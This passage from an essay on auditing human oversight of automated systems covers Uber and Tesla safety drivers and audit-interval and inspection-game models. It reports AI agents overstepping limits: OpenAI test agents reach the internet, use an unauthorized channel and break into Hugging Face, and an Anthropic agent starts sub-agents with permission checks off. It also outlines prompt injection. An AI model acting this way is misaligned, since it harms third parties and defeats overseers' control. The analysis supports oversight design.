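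Each Uber car had a camera facing inward, so the company could have found out what its operators were doing. Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked recordings at random, but that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched a recording of the operator in the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

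The 18 violations mean little without the number of recordings managers watched, which Uber couldn't supply because it kept records only of checks that found something. Violations in 18 of 1,800 recordings (1%) would suggest a few careless employees, while violations in 18 of 36 (50%) would suggest that hardly anyone followed the rule.

Normalization of deviance only partly fits this case. The company dismissed people for using phones in the driver's seat, so it never came to accept the practice. It openly decided to remove the second operator, so that wasn't drift in the sense used here, although it fits Rasmussen's picture of pressure to get more work from the same staff. The spot-checks are a better candidate for drift, if they were once random and were later done only after a complaint. But they may never have been random, in which case they were badly designed from the start.

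Snook's account, unlike the others, explains how one group can rely on a check that another group is weakening. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. To avoid braking for false alarms, the designers had also made the self-driving system wait one second after detecting an emergency, which gave the operator time to take over. Both choices had technical reasons, but both relied on a person watching the road. Meanwhile, the people running the tests had cut the number of people in the car from two to one and rarely checked what the remaining person did.

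The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed the company's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls this surprising, because the NTSB had itself accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The objection seems right as a guide to prevention, because a replacement operator would have been alone in the same car, with the same tablet and nobody watching the recordings.

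When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video. An outside review had also recommended regular, unannounced checks. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera system together "begin" to address the failures in oversight.

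### How robotaxi companies supervise their monitors now

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its approach to managing test drivers' fatigue in 2022. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes a program to prevent, monitor and respond to fatigue. *Waymo’s Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, the company's own paper, adds continued training and tracking of drivers' performance. Both documents describe the program as designed, and an outsider can't tell from them whether supervisors still carry it out.

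Electrek (2025) reports a rider's account, with video, of a Tesla robotaxi safety driver in San Francisco who fell asleep at least three times during one trip and woke each time because the car's attention alarm beeped. One ride can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an alarm can wake a driver without solving the problem. A company that counts only crashes would miss this. If it also counts alarms per hour and requires a supervisor to follow up on them, three in one trip should take the driver off the road that day.

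In Austin, Tesla first put its monitors in the robotaxis' passenger seats, with a finger on a stop button. In January 2026 it moved some of them to cars that followed the robotaxis (Hurd 2026, *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*). By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*).

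Removing the safety driver from a car shifts some responsibility to the staff who advise the car remotely. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about such staff in February 2026, argues that remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver.

Tesla has announced these changes, so they aren't drift, and they may be justified, but that depends on the evidence. In July the company told investors that its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash, and a fleet with twice that rate would have a 22% chance. Even if "notable"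 covers every crash that the police would record, the figure doesn't show whether the fleet is safer than human drivers or somewhat less safe.

### No attack yet

The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a similar argument about AI companies in a 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), a post named after the essay, quotes its central claim that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Rehberger was writing about language models that read untrusted text, such as web pages and emails. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and the model may follow them. He argues that companies know this but still let the models take consequential actions. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so they lower their guard or skip human oversight entirely.

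A clean record is even weaker evidence that a system is safe from attackers than that it is safe from accidents. O-rings fail for physical reasons, so 24 flights provide some information about the 25th, but an attacker can wait until the target is worth the trouble. A year without known attacks may mean only that nobody has tried, or that someone succeeded and nobody noticed. A company that wants evidence of security has to pay people to attack the system and count how often they succeed.

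Rehberger's claim about companies' motives is harder to assess. He describes a pattern he has observed but doesn't measure how many companies relaxed their oversight because nothing had gone wrong. Some may have relaxed it because an automated safeguard did well in tests, which is a much better reason. Anyone applying his argument to a particular company would have to check whether the document approving the change cites tests or only a year without incidents.

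### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI hadn't told them to. Staff had several chances to stop the evaluations before the break-in:

| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents accessing the internet when they aren't allowed to |
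| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents communicating through an unauthorized channel and decide that the evaluation needn't stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. Staff make repairs, and evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | The break-in at Hugging Face reaches its height |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
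| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its own agents were responsible |

The July 5 entry comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describe the June alert, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the contact on July 17. Willison (2026) reports from a talk by OpenAI staff that when the company asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

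This can look like another Challenger because agents broke the rules of their test, people noticed, the tests continued, and the next violation was worse. The break-in came about six weeks after the first observation and about two weeks after the June alert.

But normalization requires a group that gets used to something, and the published timeline doesn't show one. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the agents' message channel or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. The leaders therefore had no chance to get used to the warning. In July, they treated the problem as a security incident instead of accepting it, and repaired what they understood, though they didn't grasp what the agents' behavior meant.

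A plainer reading is that OpenAI had no reliable way to pass warnings from the people who noticed them to the people who could act on them, and that someone made a wrong judgment on June 27. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning had never covered these evaluations, so that gap wasn't a result of drift. The company estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

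The June decision alone is weak evidence about the state of the check. Even a reviewer who stops 90% of dangerous items lets one in ten through, and the published accounts don't explain why the staff thought it was safe to continue. Normalization would become the better explanation if they had dismissed ten similar alerts that month because "agents always do that", but an ordinary mistake would remain the better one if this was the first alert of its kind and they misread it. The alert records for May and June would help determine which explanation is right.

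The two readings partly overlap. A warning that stays with one team is a good example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, part of her explanation of the Challenger disaster. OpenAI itself described a "systemic failure", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, but a missing escalation path can be systemic even if nobody had come to accept rule-breaking. The evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI, which may find it easier to admit to weak procedures than to a careless culture. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but they focused on the models' behavior. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem wasn't unique to OpenAI's staff.

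OpenAI's remedies mostly fit the plainer reading. They include clearer rules about when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof was the opposite on the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe and couldn't.

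The rule could erode like any other. Pausing a large run is expensive, so responders may learn to declare alerts false just before the half-hour limit. An assessor should check what share of severe alerts staff dismiss within the half hour and whether they record a cause each time.

### A rule weakened in public

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

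Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers, who called this "moving the goalposts", were grading AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, which has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Several of them share the institute's concerns, which may have affected how harshly they judged the changes, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

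An announced rewrite is a deliberate decision, so it isn't drift as defined here. It has a dated text, and critics could object to it the same day. One argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its competitors continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer.

Still, a deliberate decision doesn't rule out normalization, since NASA's managers signed their waivers too. Challenger is a case of normalization because NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings while the design standard still allowed no damage. Anthropic changed its standard, so a reader of the policy can see what the company now promises. The comparison with NASA would be much closer if Anthropic had kept its pledge to pause and then explained, each time the pledge applied, why this case was different.

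A series of openly made decisions can also produce a result that nobody chose, as happened with the greasing of the aircraft screw. Competition is the kind of pressure that Rasmussen expected to push organizations toward the boundary, whether or not they announce each step. Someone assessing such a policy should compare it with the first version as well as the previous one, and note the reason given for each change. Evidence that a danger is smaller than expected is a reason to relax a safeguard, while a competitor's progress may be a reason to accept more risk but doesn't reduce that risk.

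### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

Dekker himself raised the best objection to stories of this kind. After an accident, investigators look for departures from procedure and always find some, because every workplace has them. He suggested that there may be as many departures before safe outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel, the advocate of Safety-II, went further and argued that changes in practice are normally a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty.

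Suppose staff in 40 of 100 control rooms renew exceptions without reviewing them. In one year, 4 of those 40 rooms have a serious accident, as do 3 of the other 60. The risk is twice as high where renewals go unreviewed, at 10% compared with 5%, but unreviewed renewals are a poor predictor for any single room, since 36 of the 40 had no accident. Investigators who visit only the seven rooms with accidents will find unreviewed renewals in most of them, and might conclude that this is how accidents happen. They can only discover the difference in risk by visiting the other 93 rooms as well.

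The Challenger launch decision is a real example of the same mistake. On the night before the launch, the engineers worried about the cold, but they and the managers discussed mainly the flights with ring damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights. Joints of the kind that failed had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The engineers and managers could have made this comparison before the launch, because the engineers had already named temperature as the danger and NASA had the data.

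An organization can therefore spot drift before an accident if someone decides in advance what to look for. The signs below come from the cases in this section and the contributing factors listed in *Rasmussen and practical drift*.

| Sign | How to check it | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| People renew exceptions without reviewing them | Count renewals that repeat the previous reason word for word | NASA waived its bar on launches flight after flight |
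| People close alarms without finding a cause | Calculate the share of closed alarms with no recorded cause, and the share that recur within a month | NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed five days before the launch |
| Supervisors record only the checks that find something | Ask how many checks they made, and of whom | Uber's reviews of its recordings |
| A safeguard has gone and nothing has replaced it | Compare today's safeguards with those on the first day | Uber's second operator |
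| A clean record is the main argument for relaxing a check | Look for test results in the approval document | Reviews of the O-ring damage |
| Warnings don't reach anyone who can stop the system | Trace five recent warnings from the person who noticed the problem | OpenAI in late May |
| Work has grown faster than the time for checking it | Divide the reviewer's available time by the number of items, for each year | The invented network |

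Nobody has shown how well these signs predict accidents at companies that use AI agents, and many safe organizations would have one or two of them. A sign is a reason to test the check, for example by planting errors, before predicting an accident.

An organization can further reduce the role of hindsight by setting limits in advance. The electricity network might decide in January that nobody may renew an exception a third time without a new risk assessment, and that an alarm stays open until someone finds its cause. If the shift manager renews the storm permission a fourth time in November with no assessment, the network has broken its own limit, even if nobody has been hurt. Hollnagel may still be right that the new practice is an improvement. If so, the assessment should show it, and the network can change the procedure.

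## Setting how often to audit

A limit such as "no third renewal without a new risk assessment" helps only if someone regularly audits whether staff follow it. How often to audit depends mainly on how quickly the human check tends to lapse, though in a few cases the law sets a minimum frequency.

### What laws and agreements require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act classifies safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, so both articles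 would probably apply to the invented network's agent if the network were in the EU.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

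Gaube and colleagues describe the oversight in Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. A reviewer who has stopped reading doesn't reduce those risks, but neither article sets how often to check for this. An inspector could complete a checklist without learning whether the reviewer is paying attention. Neither article prescribes a performance test, though a regulator might use the word "effectively" to demand one.

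Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models when its governor signed a law in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 1, 2028, the law, often called SB 315, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework (its written plan for managing catastrophic risks) and assesses the company's "internal controls" in detail.

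The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't define internal controls, as DLA Piper notes. One auditor could take the term to include the people who approve an agent's actions, and test them by planting errors. Another could only read the procedure and interview the responsible executive. The Act requires the auditor to describe the methods and information used, and the company to publish the report with any permitted redactions, so readers may be able to tell which kind of audit took place unless the company has redacted that part.

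A 2026 California law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029, without registering with the state. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor's report must describe whether the company "implemented and adhered to" its safety protocols, and disclose any material gaps in the evidence.

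Checking adherence takes more than confirming that a procedure exists. If a protocol requires an engineer to look up the crew list, the auditor has to find out whether she does. But she might open the list every time and still misunderstand it, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors she catches. The law also doesn't set how often audits must happen, because it governs how auditors work and doesn't itself require a company to hire one. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, covers how outside organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

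President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

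Of the four texts, this wording comes closest to testing whether reviewers pay attention, since an approval step isn't operating as intended if nobody reads what they approve. But the accord covers controls on AI models, and a company could decide that its human reviewers don't count as controls. The quoted text also doesn't set how often to audit. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

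*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, so that those who work properly don't lose business to those who don't. Auditors have an interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable because, without a common standard, an auditor who only reads procedures can charge less than one who tests how people perform.

Of these, only the AI Act would cover a company that merely uses an agent, and it doesn't set an interval. The operator of the invented network therefore has to work one out.

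### An interval from the rate of lapse

Safety devices can also fail unnoticed. A relief valve that has rusted shut looks like a working one until the pressure rises, so plants test their valves at regular intervals. Similarly, nobody may notice that an engineer has stopped reading what she approves until she approves something dangerous.

The simplest model assumes that a human check either works or has lapsed, that a lapse gives no signal, and that every audit finds the lapse and restores the check. It uses three symbols:

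- *λ* (lambda) is the rate of lapse per year. If a working check lasts two years on average, λ is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.
- *T* is the time between audits, in years.
- *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms.

If the rate is constant, the chance that the check still works *t* years after an audit is e^(−λt), so the chance that it has lapsed is 1 − e^(−λt). This chance is zero right after an audit and grows until the next one. Averaging it over the whole interval gives:

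share of time lapsed = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

When λT is small, the result is roughly λT ÷ 2, because a lapse occurs in a fraction of about λT of the intervals, starts halfway through on average, and lasts for the rest of the interval.

If a check lapses after two years on average and audits are annual, λT is 0.5, e^(−0.5) is 0.607, and the share is 1 − 0.393 ÷ 0.5, or 21%. The table gives the share for other intervals, and for a check that lapses after three months on average (λ = 4).

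| Mean time to lapse | Annual audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| Three months | 75% | 37% | 15% |

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers. Auditing only once a year would work tolerably well for the case in the first row, but in the second, the check would not be working for an average of nine months a year.

These shares can go into the earlier formula for dangerous actions that take effect. Suppose the engineer catches 90% of dangerous requests while the check works and 50% after it lapses, and the mean time to lapse is two years. Of the 73 dangerous requests in a year, she would miss about 14 with annual audits, 9 with quarterly audits and 8 with monthly audits, against 7 if the check never lapsed. Going from one audit a year to four therefore prevents about 1.5 dangerous actions per extra audit, while going from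 four to twelve prevents only about one for every seven extra audits.

An organization that can put a price on a lapse can use this diminishing return to choose an interval. If one audit costs *A* and a whole year with a lapsed check costs *H*, the interval with the lowest total cost is approximately:

T = √(2A ÷ (λH))

Suppose a year with a lapsed check is as bad as the cost of 50 audits. If checks last two years on average before lapsing, the best interval between audits is about three and a half months. If they last three months on average, it is about five weeks. The lapse rate is eight times as high in the second case, but the best interval is only about a third as long. An organization that is unsure of the rate can therefore still choose a reasonable interval.

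### Attention that fades within a session

Attention can fade during a shift when prompts repeat or other work competes for it, and the same formula then gives impractically short intervals. If an engineer reads carefully for two hours on average before she starts to skim, someone would have to restore her attention about every 12 minutes to keep her skimming to 5% of the time.

A yearly audit can address slow drift, such as a storm permission that never ended or a rule that has come to mean something else, because these problems last for months and tend to stay fixed for a while after someone corrects them. It can also discover that attention fades in the third hour, if the auditor sorts the results of planted errors by time of day, but no audit can prevent this. The remedy has to be part of the daily work, such as shorter turns at the queue, fewer requests or a break from other duties.

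Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks to prevent future harm. Auditing is a form of systemic oversight, but different parts of an audit usually need different intervals. A user can create a bypass with one click, so software should compare the permission settings with the exception register every night. Engineers' ability to plan switching for themselves changes over years, so a yearly test may be enough.

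### Finding out how fast the check lapses

Nobody knows the lapse rate, λ, for a new check, so the organization has to estimate it from its own audits by dividing the number of lapses found by the total years the check was working. If ten control rooms have each had a working check for about a year and auditors found three lapses, λ is about 0.3 per control room per year.

A short record without lapses is weak evidence that lapses are rare. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of seeing no lapse in *n* years of observation is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ n, so *n* clean years rule out only rates above 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After one clean year, a control room could still have a check that lapses every four months on average. Auditors need six clean years, or one clean year in each of six similar control rooms, to support a mean time to lapse of at least two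 years. These figures assume that the auditors would have noticed any lapse.

It is safer to start with short intervals and lengthen them as evidence accumulates. The organization should also set a maximum interval from the start, so that a series of modest extensions doesn't add up to an overly long interval, as happened with the aircraft screw.

### Audits that miss the lapse

Audits can miss a lapse. If each audit independently detects it with probability *d*, the lapse continues for an average of (1 − d) ÷ d more intervals after the first audit that could have found it, or one interval when *d* is one half. With annual audits, an engineer who stopped reading in March might pass the December audit and continue for another year, or longer if the next audit also misses the lapse.

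For a mean time to lapse of two years, the effect is large:

| Interval | Lapsed, if audits notice every lapse | Lapsed, if audits notice half |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 44% |
| Three months | 6% | 16% |
| One month | 2% | 6% |

Quarterly audits that each miss half of all lapses still leave the check lapsed for less time than annual audits that miss none, provided that the misses are independent. This favors frequent, modest audits over an elaborate one each year. However, the misses often aren't independent. An auditor who reads only the approval log, for example, can't see a bypass however often he reads it. Alternating between methods, such as planted errors in one quarter and observation in the next, makes the misses more nearly independent.

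The size of the lapse also affects *d*. In the earlier test with 30 planted errors and an alarm at seven misses, *d* is 84% for an engineer whose catch rate has fallen to 70%, but only 39% for one whose rate has fallen to 80%. The smaller decline would go unnoticed for about one and a half further intervals on average.

### Where the model is weak

People usually stop reading gradually, not overnight as the model assumes. If the catch rate fell by four percentage points a month after each audit and returned to 90% at the next, then with annual audits it would drop to 42% by the end of the year and average 66%. With quarterly audits it would never fall below 78% and would average 84%. The average loss is again the loss reached halfway between audits, so the formula's main lesson still holds, but harm begins well before anyone would say that the check has lapsed.

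Another assumption in the model is that each audit fully restores the check. If the engineer goes back to skimming as soon as the auditor leaves, the audit is equivalent in the formula to one that missed the lapse. So *d* is better read as the chance that an audit finds the lapse and leads to a correction that works. An organization that finds every lapse but corrects only half of them belongs in the right-hand column of the table.

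A constant rate is probably unrealistic, because it makes a check equally likely to lapse next month whether it started yesterday or has worked for three years. Habituation sets in during the first days and weeks, which makes early lapses more likely, and lost skill and staff turnover add to the risk in later years. A new check should therefore have its first audit after about a month, even if later audits are quarterly. The percentages in the tables depend on these assumptions, so they are more useful for comparing intervals than for predicting how long a particular check will be out of action.

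### Fixed and random dates

The audits considered so far come at regular intervals, which is the most efficient schedule if nobody is trying to evade them. Suppose an organization instead audits on completely random dates, four times a year on average. With a mean time to lapse of two years, the check would be lapsed 11% of the time, compared with 6% for regular audits, because some of the random gaps are much longer than three months and a lapse that begins in a long gap lasts longer.

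But people can prepare for a regular audit. An engineer who knows that the auditor comes in the first week of each quarter can read every request that week and skim them for the other twelve. Auditing on a random day within each quarter prevents most of this, and the check would still be lapsed only about 7% of the time. An engineer audited in January would know that she won't be audited again until April, unless auditors occasionally do a second audit in the same quarter.

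### The inspection game

Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*, which they developed partly for checking compliance with arms-control treaties. One player decides whether to follow a rule and the other decides whether to inspect, each without knowing what the other will do.

In the invented network, an engineer who glances at her 200 requests instead of reading them saves about 93 minutes a day. Suppose that being caught costs her as much as two extra eight-hour shifts, or 960 minutes, in retraining, closer supervision and embarrassment. If she cares only about her time, glancing pays as long as:

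minutes saved > chance of inspection × cost of being caught

The two sides are equal when the chance of inspection is 93 ÷ 960, or 9.7% a day. An unannounced inspection about once every ten working days would just deter her. If an inspector notices glancing only half the time, deterring her would take an inspection about every five working days.

If an inspector comes on one random day out of 220 working days a year, deterring an engineer would take a penalty equivalent to about 43 shifts. Managers would hesitate to impose a penalty that large, and engineers would have a strong reason to hide what they do. If the engineer knows the inspection date in advance, no penalty will deter her on the other 219 days.

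The organization also chooses how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection takes 60 minutes of staff time, and finding a shortcut is worth 600 minutes to the organization. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the engineer glances on more than 10% of days. If she always reads, inspections look like a waste and managers cut them. She can then safely glance, which makes inspections worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for her to glance on 10% of days and the organization to inspect on 9.7%, because then neither can gain by changing course.

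In this model, doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections needed to deter her, so the organization inspects on about 5% of days. She still glances on 10% of days, because that rate depends only on what an inspection costs the organization and what a finding is worth to it.

The organization can avoid this outcome by committing to an inspection rate before the engineer chooses. If it announces that it will inspect on 11% of days, and managers can't cut the budget after a run of clean results, reading every request is her best choice every day. Inspections will then find almost nothing, and someone will eventually propose cutting them to save money. But the results are clean because of the inspections, so they aren't evidence that the organization can do without them.

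Planted errors can provide the daily chance of inspection with little extra work. If each of an engineer's 200 daily requests has a 1% chance of being followed by a planted error, she will receive at least one on about 87% of days. But at that rate, a careful engineer who catches 90% of planted errors will still miss one every five days on average, so she can't be penalized for a single miss.

The model applies only to shortcuts that people choose. An engineer who no longer notices the prompt because she has seen it 10,000 times isn't weighing 93 minutes against 960, and threatening her won't restore her attention. People who do choose respond to how likely they think an inspection is. Since people who learn from experience tend to underweight rare events, frequent inspections with mild consequences probably deter better than rare ones with severe consequences. Game theory can't establish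 whether real inspections change behavior, so that requires evidence from workplaces.

### Events that should trigger an audit

Some changes make a lapse much more likely, so it would be careless to wait for the next scheduled audit after one of them. The thresholds below are examples for the invented network.

| Event | Why the check may have weakened | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version of the agent | Engineers learned to spot the old version's mistakes | Any change of model, or updates that together change how the agent plans |
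| New tools or permissions for the agent | Requests can have consequences that engineers haven't seen before | Any permission for an irreversible action |
| Rise in volume | Each request gets less time | Less than 25 seconds of reading time per request for a week |
| New approval screen or fewer staff | The change may have removed information or a second pair of eyes | Any such change |
| Near miss or incident | Something has already passed the check | Any dangerous action that took effect, even if it did no harm |
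| Repeated exception | A temporary bypass is becoming permanent | Third renewal |
| Change in the log | Engineers may have stopped reading | Typical review time falls by a third within a month |

The Illinois law requires reports rather than audits when similar events occur. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. The law also requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial.

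An organization that audits its own checks needs a similar rule, since twenty small updates can change an agent as much as one large update without any of them triggering an audit. It can avoid this by comparing each new version with the version in use at the last audit rather than the previous version.

An engineer who has just received a new version of an agent will probably watch it closely, so an audit in the first week would measure her at her best. That audit is still worth doing because it shows whether she can recognize its mistakes. A second audit about a month later shows whether she still looks for them once the novelty has worn off.

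Triggered audits can't replace regular ones, because slow drift may never cross a threshold and a near miss starts an audit only if someone reports it. Nobody had reported Uber's operator before the Tempe crash. Where possible, software should monitor the thresholds and open audits automatically, so that a busy manager doesn't have to decide whether a rise in volume counts. A triggered audit also shouldn't replace the quarter's random one, or engineers will know after every incident that there won't be another audit until the next quarter.

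## Carrying out the audit and choosing who does it

A reviewer can't stop a request that never reaches her, so an audit should begin with the routes an agent can take around the human check. It makes sense to check next how well she judges the requests she does see and whether her refusals have any effect. In the hypothetical network, the auditor traces every path to a breaker, compares the exception register with the settings, has a second reviewer judge old decisions, watches live work, interviews the engineers, tests refusals, and reports his findings.

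### Tracing paths and checking exceptions

The auditor lists everything that can operate a breaker. Besides the agent's ordinary account, the list may include maintenance tools, scheduled jobs, the software supplier's remote access, and any other agents the first one can start. For each one, he checks whether an engineer must approve the action before the breaker moves. He then matches each operation in the breakers' own records with an approval. Comparing only the totals could mislead him, because ten approved actions that the agent never carried out would offset ten operations that nobody approved.

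Forgotten instructions can let AI agents bypass checks. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and the company's monitoring didn't cover them. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An auditor who asked which agents could start others, and with what permissions, might have found the problem before the agent deleted the jobs.

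Next, the auditor exports the permissions from the running system, since a configuration document may be out of date, and compares them with the exception register. He looks for permissions without an entry and for entries without a permission. An unmatched entry may be left over from a permission that was removed, but the permission may also be stored somewhere he hasn't looked. He should also try out each permission on a test system, since a rule that names only Python can in effect allow everything.

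### Judging old decisions a second time

An experienced engineer from another district then judges a sample of past requests without seeing what the first engineer decided. She should see the request and the crew list as they were at the time, but not what happened afterwards, because people who know that a decision ended badly tend to judge it more harshly. If the two engineers disagree, a third decides who was right.

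A random sample of 100 requests would be almost useless, because it would include a dangerous one only about 10% of the time. The auditor should pick requests that are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose a crew is working nearby in 5% of requests, and those requests include 80% of the dangerous ones. That is about 900 requests a quarter, of which 14 or 15 are dangerous. Reading all 900 at two minutes each takes 30 hours.

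Suppose the second reviewer finds ten dangerous requests, and the first engineer had refused six of them. This suggests a catch rate of about 60%, although with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The auditor can also estimate how many dangerous requests got past both engineers, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

dangerous requests in the sample = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

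If the first engineer refused nine dangerous requests, the second found ten, and six of these were found by both, the estimated total is 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15. Together they found 13, so both missed about two. The method assumes that their misses are independent, but in practice both will tend to miss the same obscure faults. The true total is therefore probably higher than 15, and the first engineer's catch rate lower than 9 ÷ 15, or 60%.

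The sample should also include warnings that reviewers dismissed, because an auditor who samples only what they approved would never see the warnings they were wrong to dismiss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that flags flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, and passes them to human reviewers. In some cases the reviewers dismissed a correct warning as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in use longer than it should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

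### Watching, asking and refusing

The auditor sits in the control room for whole shifts, including a night shift and a busy day shift, and notes what the engineer opens and reads before she answers. His presence will probably make her more careful, but he can estimate by how much by comparing her response times in the log. If she takes 29 seconds per request while he watches and 12 on other nights, he knows the night he watched wasn't typical.

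The auditor interviews the engineers after observing them, so that he can ask about particular moments. He might ask an engineer when she last refused a request, what happened next, and what she would do if the agent kept proposing the same action. He can check some of the answers against the log. If an engineer remembers refusing something last week but her last recorded refusal was in March, she may be describing how she thinks the job should work.

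The auditor tests whether a refusal stops the agent by using a breaker that is out of service. He has the agent request an action, has an engineer refuse it, and checks the breaker itself, because the screen might display "refused" even if the breaker operates. He then monitors the agent for an hour, since it may send the same request to another engineer or reach the same result through two smaller actions that each look harmless. He also leaves a request unanswered, presses the stop button halfway through a sequence, and shuts down the approval server. In each case, the agent should take no further action until an engineer approves it.

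### One page of findings

Each finding needs evidence, a correction, an owner and a date. If the auditor discovers that dangerous actions can currently get through, he tells the shift manager the same day rather than waiting for the report. The following page and the network are both invented.

*Engineers' approval of switching requests, April to June. The check does not work as designed. A refusal stopped the action in all 12 tests, but unanswered requests took effect, and 412 of the agent's 18,552 switching operations had no matching approval.*

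| Finding | Evidence | Correction | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests take effect | The agent acted after 15 minutes without an answer, and the log recorded "approved" | Treat silence as refusal | Head of control software | 6 July, the day of the test |
| A storm permission outlived its expiry date | The register shows it ending on 12 May; the agent has used it for 380 operations since | Withdraw it, and make every permission expire automatically | Shift manager, northern district | 7 July |
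| A maintenance account can switch lines without approval | 32 operations | Remove the account's switching rights | Head of control software | 10 July |
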